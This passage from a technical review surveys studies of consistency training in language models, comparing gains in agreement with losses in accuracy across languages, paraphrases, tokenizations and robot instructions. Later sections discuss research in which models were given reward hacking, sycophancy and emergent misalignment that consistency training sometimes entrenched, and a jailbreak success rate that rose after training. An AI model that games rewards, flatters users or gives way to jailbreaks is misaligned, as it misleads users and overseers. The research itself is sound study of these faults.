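| Swahili counts ten times as much | 59.5 | −11.74 | +0.18 |
| English counts ten times as much | 56.6 | slightly up | +4.24 |

The first two weightings produced almost the same agreement, but the second reduced English accuracy by more than twice as much. The weighting that favoured English raised agreement a little less, and neither language lost accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore depended on which answers the languages converged on, and someone choosing by RankC alone would have picked the worst of the three weightings.

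DCO's loss uses no labels, but choosing the right weighting requires knowing which language is more reliable, and Liu and colleagues knew this from labelled tests. They also relied on labels when they left Swahili and Yoruba out of the 12-language experiment, partly because most models did no better than chance in those languages.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the same loss could be used on paraphrases, though their experiments cover only languages.

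### Four methods on the same tests

*A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) compares DCO with three other methods. Three of the five authors also worked on DCO, so this is not an independent replication. The team used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets: MMMLU, the commonsense quiz XCSQA, and BMLAMA, which asks for facts such as the capital of Italy. They trained each model both on English paired with one other language and on all the languages together, which gives 18 combinations of model, dataset and training setup.

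DCO raised RankC in all 18 cases and accuracy in 17. The exception was Gemma 3 on MMMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.41 points. Accuracy rose by 11 to 20 points on BMLAMA, but by less than 6 on the other two datasets.

Another method trains the model to prefer its English answer whenever its answer in another language differs. Since models usually do best in English, copying the English answers perfectly should make answers in the other languages more accurate. In practice, of 18 combinations, RankC and accuracy both rose in seven, both fell in five, and moved apart in six, where RankC rose while accuracy fell. The table shows some of the results for training on one language pair at a time.

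| Model | Dataset | RankC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | BMLAMA | +17.73 | +13.44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMMLU | −7.92 | −11.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XCSQA | −7.23 | −12.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMMLU | +5.33 | −3.80 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | MMMLU | +3.46 | −2.95 |

Qwen lost both accuracy and agreement on MMMLU and XCSQA, so the training did not trade one for the other. It seems to have simply damaged the model's answers. The Gemma and Aya results do show a trade-off, but with much smaller losses in accuracy.

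Both measures rose in all six BMLAMA combinations, where the answers are names and other words. Accuracy fell only on the two multiple-choice datasets, where the answer is a letter. Qi and colleagues suspect that this kind of training is brittle when the answers are abstract letters. A model may also carry a preference for one letter over to unrelated questions, as happened when training rewarded majority votes.

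In this comparison, CALM changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +2.1 points. The answers it trained towards were right only 39% to 60% of the time. Training towards such answers can still help a little if the answers they replace are right even less often.

The largest rise in agreement came from INCLINE, which adjusts a model's internal states as it runs instead of training its weights. After being fitted to BMLAMA, it raised Aya's RankC on MMMLU by 26.50 points, but accuracy fell by 27.19 points to about 25%, the level of guessing. Both changes occurred because the model now chose nearly the same letter every time.

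DCO's gains also depended on the answer format. Training on BMLAMA hardly changed results on MMMLU, while training on XCSQA, which has lettered answers like MMMLU, raised RankC on MMMLU by 4 to 7 points. In the earlier study by Liu and colleagues, training on 390 microeconomics questions from MMMLU raised RankC by about 11 points on the other subjects tested. The model probably learns, in part, to rank letters consistently.

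Some questions, such as whether to tip after a restaurant meal, should have different answers in different languages because customs differ between countries. Qi and colleagues tested the DCO models on open-ended questions about everyday life in several countries. Most changes in accuracy were smaller than a point, but in one case Gemma 3's accuracy in languages other than English fell by 4.28 points.

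### The same text in different tokens

Versions of a prompt can also have the same text but different tokens, the units in which a model reads text. A tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, although other splits are possible. For example, "banana" might be one token or "ban" followed by "ana". Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, trained models to respond in the same way to different splits. They prove that retokenizing only the prompt leaves the best attainable model unchanged, so in principle this training need not reduce accuracy.

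A frozen copy of the model receives the usual split of the input, while the model in training receives eight other splits and learns to match the copy's output. This requires no labels. The target comes from the split the model handles best, so poor outputs from the other splits cannot change it, even if they are the majority.

The main purpose was to make models refuse harmful requests however the text is split into tokens. On OLMo 2 7B, the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests under adversarial tokenization fell from 40% to 2–4%. The improvement carried over to prompts with random misspellings, which the training did not include.

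Benchmark accuracy fell in every case, and the size of the drop depended on the model and on what the training matched. The table shows the changes, in points, on MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

| Model | What the training matched | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Output probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
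| OLMo 2 7B | Internal state at the end of the prompt | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Internal states there and during the answer | −1.2 | −4.5 | −10.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Output probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Internal state at the end of the prompt | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Internal states there and during the answer | −0.5 | −2.4 | −13.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Output probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
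| Gemma 3 4B | Internal state at the end of the prompt | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Internal states there and during the answer | −1.1 | −7.7 | −13.7 |

Matching the internal state only at the end of the prompt caused the worst losses. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 74.5% to 20.4%, and the model gave degenerate replies, such as a single repeated token, to 29% of a set of harmless prompts. Also matching the states during the answer avoided most of this damage, probably because matching only at the end of the prompt did nothing to preserve how the model writes the rest of its reply.

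In a control run, Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo to reproduce the frozen copy's replies using only the usual split, so there were no other versions to agree with. Its scores still fell by 2.0 points on MMLU, 4.2 on GSM8K and 6.7 on IFEval, an average of 4.3. With the alternative splits included, they fell by 0.6, 6.4 and 5.9 points, which also average 4.3. For this model and this form of training, agreement did not measurably add to the average drop, which seems to have come from fine-tuning the model on its own replies.

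The OLMo result makes it more plausible that the lower win rates of Cao and colleagues' Llama 2 models had the same cause. It is weaker evidence about the cause of the much larger losses in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, because Wolf and colleagues ran the control only on OLMo.

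## What changes when correct labels are added

The OLMo control run separated the effect of agreement from the effect of fine-tuning, and experiments with correct labels can separate it from the effect of having no labels. If a consistency loss lowers accuracy without labels but not with them, the missing labels caused the drop, rather than agreement itself. The best test compares labelled training with and without a consistency loss, but several supervised studies leave out the version without it.

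### A model that answered "yes" to everything

In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, using yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. In one case, the model firmly answered "yes" to "Is there pleural effusion?" but leaned towards "no" for "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same thing.

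They first used a consistency loss alone. If p and p′ are the model's yes/no probabilities under two wordings, the loss is

L_cons = ½ [KL(p ‖ p′) + KL(p′ ‖ p)].

Within one pass through the training data, the model came to answer "yes" to every question, which this loss doesn't penalise, and its accuracy fell to chance.

Sadanandan and Behzadan then added the cross-entropy for the correct answer y under both wordings:

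L = L_cons + λ [−log p(y) − log p′(y)], with λ = 1.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.4 under the other. The consistency term is 0.65 whichever answer is correct, but the label term is 1.02 if the answer is "yes" and 2.81 if it is "no". The label term also penalizes collapse. If half of the correct answers are "no", the average label term is 4.6 for a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.99, compared with 1.4 for a model that always gives it 0.5.

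With 500 labelled pairs of questions, the combined loss avoided collapse:

| Test set | Questions | Share of answers that change with the wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 158 | 14.6% → 4.4% | 84.2% → 82.3% |
| PadChest | 250 | 13.6% → 7.8% | 66.4% → 69.4% |

The accuracy loss on MIMIC-CXR is three questions, which is not statistically significant, though a test this small could miss a real loss of several points. Agreement also increased on PadChest, a set of X-rays the model did not train on.

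Swarm distillation avoided collapse on most datasets with a label-free rule for choosing checkpoints, so Sadanandan and Behzadan go too far in calling collapse a fundamental limitation of consistency training without supervision. They report no run with the label term alone, so the labels may have produced some of the extra agreement. The consistency term probably contributed too, because agreement improved less in early trials that gave the labels more weight.

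The model's way of reaching answers can also change without affecting its accuracy. In a follow-up, *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026), the same two researchers compared MedGemma's answers with and without the X-ray. They tested the base model and two versions trained for consistency, one with LoRA corrections in five of its 34 layers and one with corrections in all 34. The first two columns of results come from 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, and the second is calculated from the paper's counts.

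| Version | Answer changes with the wording | Same answer without the X-ray | Accuracy on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.9% | 55% | 42.3% |
| Five layers trained | 20.4% | 65% | 71.7% |
| All layers trained | 4.1% | 81% | 41.5% |

As agreement rose, the answers depended less on the image. The 71.7% accuracy is also lower than the 81% a model would get by always answering "yes" to these PadChest questions. The paper describes the training loss only as a symmetric KL divergence, so these versions may not have used labels. *PSF-Med* (2026), the pair's benchmark paper, warns that models without this training may also give stable answers because they rely on the question's text instead of the image.

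### The same labels with and without a consistency loss

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, include the comparison missing from the medical study. They trained four base models with correct answers from 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues used the same 11 datasets for swarm distillation.

The study tests two methods that add a loss to labelled training. PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output probabilities under two wordings:

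L = CE_original + CE_paraphrase + λ JSD,

where CE is the cross-entropy for the correct answer. CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning) instead adds a contrastive loss, which makes the model's internal states more alike for different wordings of one question and less alike for different questions.

The plain alternatives use labels and varied templates without any added loss. The table gives average Rouge-L scores across templates, with the worst template's score in brackets. Rouge-L measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

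| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template per dataset | 51.4 (30.8) | 47.9 (21.0) | 63.4 (41.6) | 63.9 (51.9) |
| Varied templates, shuffled | 55.4 (40.6) | 53.1 (31.0) | 66.8 (48.5) | 64.2 (45.8) |
| Varied, one template per batch | 56.3 (44.9) | 53.4 (36.3) | 65.3 (46.2) | 64.5 (49.3) |
| PPCL | 52.1 (36.8) | 53.1 (31.6) | 65.9 (48.0) | 64.9 (47.0) |
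| CoIN | 52.9 (39.2) | 51.1 (30.2) | 67.3 (48.0) | 64.3 (53.0) |

Varied templates raised the average score of every model, and the added losses rarely raised it further. The main exception was CoIN, which had the highest average of any method on Qwen3 8B.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also measured accuracy by having the models rank the permitted answers. Compared with shuffled templates, PPCL changed average accuracy by −1.1 points on Qwen3 0.6B, −1.4 on Llama 3.2 1B, −0.2 on Qwen3 8B and +2.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The mean change is about −0.1 points, so with labels present, the consistency loss barely reduced average accuracy. The comparison isn't exact, because PPCL could use only templates that expect the same answer text.

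PPCL also had little benefit, which makes its small loss of accuracy less informative. It made Llama 3.2 1B more consistent on new questions from the training tasks, where the divergence between templates was 0.024, compared with 0.032 for shuffled templates. It did not improve consistency on the 11 new datasets, where the divergence was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 with shuffled templates. CoIN had a similar problem. It strongly separated the model's internal states for different questions at the end of the correct answer, but hardly at all at the end of the prompt, where the model has to start answering.

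Flip-Flop Consistency's gains usually did carry over to other datasets, but Hejabi and colleagues compared it with an untrained model. Here, the baseline is labelled training on varied templates, which already makes a model much more consistent. On the training tasks, training with shuffled templates alone cut Llama 3.2 1B's divergence from 0.109 to 0.032.

Scores still depended heavily on prompt wording. Across the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 40–57% of the average score. Calculated from scores averaged over the four models, the gap is about 45% for shuffled templates, 47% for PPCL and 43% for CoIN.

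Even with correct labels, a consistency loss can lower scores if its weight is large enough to overwhelm the labels. In a short trial on Qwen3 0.6B, raising PPCL's consistency weight λ from 0.1 to 10 improved the worst template's score from 34.9 to 36.7 but lowered the average from 50.9 to 49.5. At λ = 100, the average fell to 35.3 and the worst score to 11.0.

Sadrieh and Štefánik tuned the weight of the PPCL loss only on the two small models and did not tune CoIN's at all, so better settings might help. Their models have at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks have short answers.

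Two other studies with a labelled control also found little or no loss of accuracy. In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer paraphrased questions by choosing from a list that included the correct answer, then trained Llama 2 7B Chat on its choices. By human judgement, the base model was 49.9% accurate, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 52.3%, and fine-tuning with the paraphrases raised it to 53.1%. A consistency score based on whether one answer implies another rose from 21.8 to 23.2 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 26.5 with the paraphrases. Of the standard benchmarks, only GSM8K scores fell significantly after fine-tuning.

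In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a consistency loss changed the accuracy of a small classifier of user requests from 91.6% to 90.9% and its consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%. Both differences are within the noise.

### When templates share a batch

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tried putting every template for a question into the same batch, so that each update has to work for all of them. This resembles consistency losses that compare several wordings in one step, but the training used only ordinary cross-entropy.

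| Model | Best template, one per batch | Best, all together | Worst template, one per batch | Worst, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.8 | 62.7 | 44.9 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.4 | 60.8 | 36.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.0 | 75.8 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 46.4 |

On the two small models, combining the templates narrowed the gap, but mainly by lowering the best score. For Llama 3.2 1B, the gap shrank by 4.2 points, 2.6 of which came from a drop in the best template's score. The gap barely changed on Qwen3 8B and widened on Llama 3.1 8B.

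Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the weaker results to conflicting gradients. A gradient gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. They computed a separate gradient for each template, and at least two templates gave different directions for 57% of the trainable parameters in Llama 3.2 1B and 64% in Llama 3.1 8B. The conflict was strongest in the earliest layers, which process the wording most directly.

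These percentages overstate the conflict. The average cosine between two templates' gradients was about 0.54, so their overall directions were fairly similar. If the gradients were otherwise random, at least two of four templates would disagree in sign on about 57% of the parameters, and at least two of five on about 64%. The sign counts therefore add little to the cosine.

The cosine also determines how much of the update cancels. Averaging five equally long gradients with a cosine of 0.54 loses about a fifth of their length, according to the vector formula used earlier to explain why wrong votes can cancel. This is close to the measured loss of 18–20%.

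Training on one template per batch doesn't remove the conflict, because successive batches still push the parameters in different directions. A simpler possible explanation for the worse results is that batches containing all the templates cover fewer questions. The training datasets have about six templates each, so such a batch of 256 examples contains only about 43 different questions. The study did not test the two explanations separately.

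### Two results from robotics

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. This version had learned ten simulated tasks, each with a single fixed instruction. Rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%.

They trained it further on demonstrations of the correct actions, which serve as labels. In some runs, they also added a symmetric KL term between the action probabilities for the original and reworded instructions. Each success rate in the table comes from 250 attempts.

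| Further training | Original instruction | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% |
| Original instructions only | 82.8% | 50.8% |
| Reworded instructions only | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| Half original, half reworded | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Both, with a consistency term (λ = 0.1) | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Both, with a consistency term (λ = 1) | 84.4% | 81.6% |

The drop in success caused by rewording almost disappeared when the model was trained on reworded instructions paired with the correct actions. Adding the consistency term made no clear difference. With the term at λ = 1, success rose by 2.8 points on the original instructions and fell by 2.0 on the reworded ones compared with training without the term, and both changes are within the noise.

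The model still followed its instructions after training. Li and colleagues tested this by giving it the instruction for a different task and counting how often it completed the original one anyway. It did so 2.4% of the time before training, 2.8% after training on reworded instructions and 4.8% with the consistency term at λ = 1.

A second robotics study reports large gains with a consistency term. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, worked with models that watch a robot and score its progress on a task from 1 to 5. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on human scores and added a penalty for variation between wordings:

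L = L_pred + λ Var(r₁, …, r_K),

where L_pred is the loss on the human score and r_k is the model's score under wording k. They counted a contradiction when one wording led to a score of 1 or 2 and another to a score of 4 or 5 for the same recording. The mean error is the distance between the model's average score and the human score. RoboReward-4B is an existing model trained on labelled robot recordings.

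| Type of rewording | Contradictions, before → after | RoboReward-4B | Mean error, before → after | RoboReward-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 7.6% → 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.05 → 0.24 | 0.32 |
| New sentence structure | 16.8% → 4.8% | 7.2% | 1.00 → 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Action described as a goal, or the reverse | 20.0% → 5.7% | 8.6% | 1.02 → 0.37 | 0.46 |

Robustness and accuracy both improved greatly, but Jeung and colleagues report no run that used the human scores without the penalty. RoboReward-4B nearly matches these results, so the labels probably account for most of the improvement. The robotics studies therefore conflict less than they seem. Only the OpenVLA study isolates the effect of the consistency term, and it found no clear benefit.

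### What the labels supply

Arithmetic helps explain why a consistency term adds so little when every wording already has a label. Suppose the loss is the squared error, y is the correct score and r̄ is the model's average score over K wordings. Then

(1/K) Σ (r_k − y)² = (r̄ − y)² + Var(r₁, …, r_K).

The labelled loss already includes the variance between wordings, so a separate penalty only gives that variance more weight. Cross-entropy doesn't split up in exactly this way, but it also penalises any wording that leads to a wrong answer. Without labels, the variance is the only part of the loss that training can measure.

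The OpenVLA result is the best evidence that a model can become more robust to wording without losing accuracy. Training on reworded instructions raised success on them by 32.8 points compared with a control trained only on the original instructions. Success on the original instructions was 1.2 points lower, well within the noise. The language experiments don't test this properly because the consistency losses added too little agreement on new tasks.

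A result with labels can't show that training without them would be equally safe, because the labels also determine which answer the wordings converge on. For OpenVLA, the agreed answer would have been a poor target. When Li and colleagues ran the untrained model on three reworded instructions and always took the action closest to the other two, it succeeded only 53.2% of the time. The model succeeded 85.6% of the time on the original instruction, so its response to that instruction would have been a much better target, and would have needed no new labels. Li and colleagues did not try this. It would work only if the user knew which wording to trust, and most of the question-answering tasks in consistency training have no such wording.

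## When the most stable behaviour is the wrong one

When nobody knows which wording of a prompt to trust, consistency training can only strengthen something the model already does. This should help if the model's most stable behaviour is answering correctly, but if that behaviour is repeating a mistake or agreeing with whatever the user believes, training may entrench it. Repeated voting can lock a model into a wrong majority answer, and the same might happen with much broader habits.

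### The case for consistency as a general goal

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train for self-consistency in general instead of patching one inconsistency at a time. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it misses faults that show only when someone compares two answers. For example, a model may praise a plan to its supporter and criticise it to its opponent, and each reply may look reasonable on its own.

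Their framework scores related inputs together. For two wordings of a question, the score φ is 0 if the answers match and −1 if they don't, so its average over pairs of prompts is P_o − 1. Maximising this average therefore maximises agreement, and a model that says "yes" to everything gets the top score.

Pres and colleagues expect this problem and propose either combining the consistency score with ordinary training on good answers or limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point. The first remedy requires the supervision that unsupervised methods do without.

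They also consider the objection that someone still has to specify which answers should match. They reply that judging whether two answers are consistent is much easier than writing a good one, and that current models can do this. That seems right for paraphrases, but being able to check agreement easily doesn't make correctness any easier to check. They call lost accuracy an open empirical question, and suggest that a model people can predict and audit might be worth some loss.

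### Seven methods and four faults

One of the studies they cite is a warning. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then trained them for consistency:

- Reward hacking is exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
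- Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples, in this case risky financial advice.
- Reliance on a spurious cue, in this case, means rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- Sycophancy, in this case, means confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

Five of the seven methods train the model on new text it writes itself. Self-Confidence samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability. Diverse-Decoding generates three answers in different ways, and a separate ranking model picks one. In Self-Refinement the model revises a draft, and in Self-Rewarding it puts its own score before its answer. Multi-View is the closest to consistency training across prompts. It prompts the model for a plain answer, an answer with reasoning and an answer in a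 structured format, and keeps the plain one only if it agrees with at least one of the others.

The other two methods use pairs of prompts, one with a misleading addition and one without. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the model's outputs on the two prompts, and activation consistency training (ACT) matches its internal states.

| Fault | Average rate before | Runs in which it fell | Average change, five text methods | ACT | BCT |
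|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1% | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18.0% | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious cue | 40.3% | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6% | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The changes are in percentage points. Africa and Mani put more weight on the share of runs than on the size of the effect, because the size varied enormously. They count 602 runs, but their tables add up to 682, apparently because the count of 602 includes only half of the ACT and BCT runs.

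Reward hacking and sycophancy started at almost the same rate, but one usually fell and the other usually rose, so the training can't simply have strengthened whatever the models did most often.

### What happened to the benchmarks

The paper's appendix also gives scores on MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA, which are more directly relevant to accuracy. TruthfulQA consists of questions that can lead people to repeat common misconceptions.

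| Method | MMLU | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five text methods | 52.2–52.9% | 20.7–29.0% | 34.7–39.0% |
| ACT | 28.2% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| BCT | 25.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the ACT and BCT models had almost no measurable knowledge left. Their GPQA scores were far below chance, which suggests that they often failed to give a readable answer.

The appendix gives no scores from before consistency training, so this result doesn't show that the training caused a huge loss of accuracy. The faults came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, which could have caused some of the loss. The reported averages also conflict. The 482 runs with the five text methods average about 52% on MMLU when grouped by method, but what appear to be the same runs average between 24.9% and 42.1% when grouped by model.

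If the table by method is correct, ACT and BCT probably did serious harm, since all seven methods started from the same kind of faulty model. That harm would also make their large reductions in reward hacking less impressive, because a model that can no longer answer exam questions may also have lost the ability to exploit a scoring rule.

The two methods do not always cause this harm. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied both to ordinary instruction-tuned models and found almost no change on a sample of MMLU questions. They report the largest change as 0.02%, which would be one question in 5,000, so they may mean two percentage points. Africa co-wrote both studies.

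### Does choosing the best answer spread the fault?

Africa and Mani first tried to explain their results through selection. Suppose a method samples k answers, scores each and keeps the highest-scoring one. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s shows the fault. They prove that if η never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer shows the fault at least as often as a random one, and increasing k can't lower that rate. If η never rises, the reverse holds. This happens because the highest of several scores tends to exceed a single score, so selection moves the training text towards whatever accompanies high scores.

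For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. The fault appears in 40% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones, so a random answer shows it 30% of the time. Out of three answers, at least one has a high score with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The chosen answer then shows the fault with probability

0.875 × 0.4 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 37.5%.

If the two rates were swapped, selection would lower the fault to 22.5%. If both were 30%, selection would change nothing.

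The proof works for any yes-or-no property of an answer, so it still holds if "faulty" is replaced with "wrong". Choosing the answers a model is most confident in should improve the training text if those answers are more likely than the others to be correct, and worsen it if they are more likely to be wrong.

In the experiments, however, the scores were only weakly related to the faults. For instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across score deciles. Selecting by score could therefore change the rate in the training text by a few points at most, but reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in the 70-billion-parameter models.

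Removing selection also made little difference. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidate answers for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and one fault, reward hacking. The table shows the change in reward hacking, in percent.

| Method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
| Diverse-Decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
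| Self-Rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

With one candidate there is nothing to select, but the fault rate fell about as much as it did with more candidates, or further. The reported falls are probably relative changes rather than percentage points, because a companion experiment lists a fall of 39.0 from the same starting rate of 22.78%.

### An unselected answer as the control

A broader control, greedy self-training, trains the model on its most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or filtering. Africa and Mani ran it on four models for all four faults. The most useful comparison here is with Multi-View, which also uses the model's most probable answer and differs mainly in its agreement filter.

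| Fault | Greedy self-training | Multi-View |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −2.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Spurious cue | +1.2 | +2.5 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | +4.2 |

The filter made no detectable difference to reward hacking, but it may have affected sycophancy. On the models and random seeds the two methods share, sycophancy ended up 7.2 points higher with Multi-View. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and the study makes many such comparisons, so this is weak evidence. Results pointed the same way when an outside reward model picked the answers, with sycophancy falling in only two of 20 runs.

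So selection doesn't explain most of the effects, but it may explain part of the one that Africa and Mani worry about most.

### Is stability the explanation?

Africa and Mani suspect that sycophancy survives because it is coherent. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from repeating a question to guessing the test cases. To measure this difference, they compared the text that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for the same prompts, and found that the models' outputs diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

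This measure is indirect because it shows that two models differ, not that one model changes its behaviour when the prompt changes. A better test would measure, before training, how often each fault persists when the prompt is reworded, and then check whether the more stable faults become more common after training.

The results for the largest models, at 70 billion parameters, are also harder to explain, because reward hacking rose in all ten runs. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently, which would fit the explanation, but they proposed this after seeing the result. The idea that consistency training strengthens whatever is stable is plausible, and for a single answer it follows from the arithmetic of voting, but it is still a hypothesis for broad habits like these.

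### How far the result reaches

The added sycophancy came mostly from one model. The five text methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the plain pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but changed it by only −0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Since the average increase over five models was about 4 points, the other three must have gained around half a point or less on average. Africa and Mani credit instruction tuning with preventing the increase, but two of those three, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, also appear to be plain pretrained models.

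The share of runs counts only those in which the fault became less common, so a run with no change counts against the training.

The faults were artificial. The sycophantic models learned theirs from about 20 examples in which the user was always right, and most users will never encounter a model trained that way. On ordinary instruction-tuned models, consistency training usually reduces sycophancy. The best of the four methods Gautam and colleagues tested cut the influence of a user's suggested answer to about 2% of its original level. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the training target. An ordinary model usually gives an honest answer when the user suggests nothing, so training strengthens honesty, whereas their models often showed the fault even without a suggestion.

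A behaviour that is a good training target for one situation can be a bad one for another. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm while a user kept rejecting its answers, its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 out of 10. But the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, rose from 49% to 87%. The model seems to have learned to keep engaging under pressure, including when it should refuse.

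Ordinary models also give wrong answers that consistency training can strengthen. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two instruction-tuned models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". The hint was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. BCT used each model's answer without the hint as the target, and on those 239 questions the target was wrong 144 times for Gemma 2 2B and 114 times for Llama 3.1 8B. All four methods tested reduced the influence of correct hints about as much as that of wrong ones. Accuracy on questions without hints fell by at most five points.

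### Could self-generated text explain lost accuracy?

Africa and Mani favour a distribution shift as the explanation for most of their effects, meaning that the text the model trains on differs from what it would normally write. Their evidence is the flat scores, the results with a single candidate, and the finding that the source of the training text mattered more than its quality. When they replaced half of the text with answers from a stronger model, the fall in reward hacking nearly disappeared.

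Where the shift comes from is less obvious than it sounds. If a model trains on random samples of its own output, the average first update is zero, because

Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The text has to differ from the model's normal output. Taking only the most probable answer makes it differ, as does sampling with reduced randomness. At the temperature of 0.7 that Self-Confidence uses, a one-token answer with a probability of 60% turns up about 64% of the time. Filters, revisions and length limits change the text further. Even pure random samples can do harm if the model trains on a small set of them many times, because it may start to memorise them.

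It is not yet known whether this shift also explains losses of accuracy. The best evidence comes from *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of training a model to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. Both trained the model to match a frozen copy of itself that received the prompt without the addition. One method stored the copy's answers and trained the model on them. In the other, the model wrote a new answer to the altered prompt at every training step, and the copy scored each token.

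Training on stored answers caused several losses of ability, including a 28-point drop on MATH-500. Training on fresh answers largely avoided these losses and also made the models more consistent in the intended way, cutting sycophancy from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for stored answers. The version that removed more of the unwanted inconsistency therefore lost less ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement itself causes the losses. The two versions also use different loss functions, so the use of stored rather than fresh answers may not be the only cause.

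*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model on stored answers makes it forget more of its earlier abilities than training on fresh ones. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that models forget less when trained on fresh samples. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) presents a theory in which training on self-generated data always causes forgetting, but it counts any change in the model's predictions as forgetting, so the theory doesn't imply that accuracy must fall.

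Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, identify one way training could reduce accuracy. Mathematics performance fell by up to 40% when the teacher had extra information about the problem. The teacher's solutions expressed less doubt, and the trained model stopped expressing doubt too, which hurt its performance on unfamiliar problems. This may matter less in consistency training across prompts when the teacher is given only another wording, with no extra information.

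This explanation fits long answers better than short ones. A model that trains on its own paragraphs can pick up many small changes in how it reasons and writes, but a one-word label leaves little room for them. The explanation could therefore plausibly account for the lower win rates of the Llama 2 models and OLMo's losses on its own replies. It is a poor explanation for the drop on WSC, the clearest loss on a short-answer task, because accuracy held steady when each prompt was trained on its own predictions and fell only when prompts were trained on one another's.
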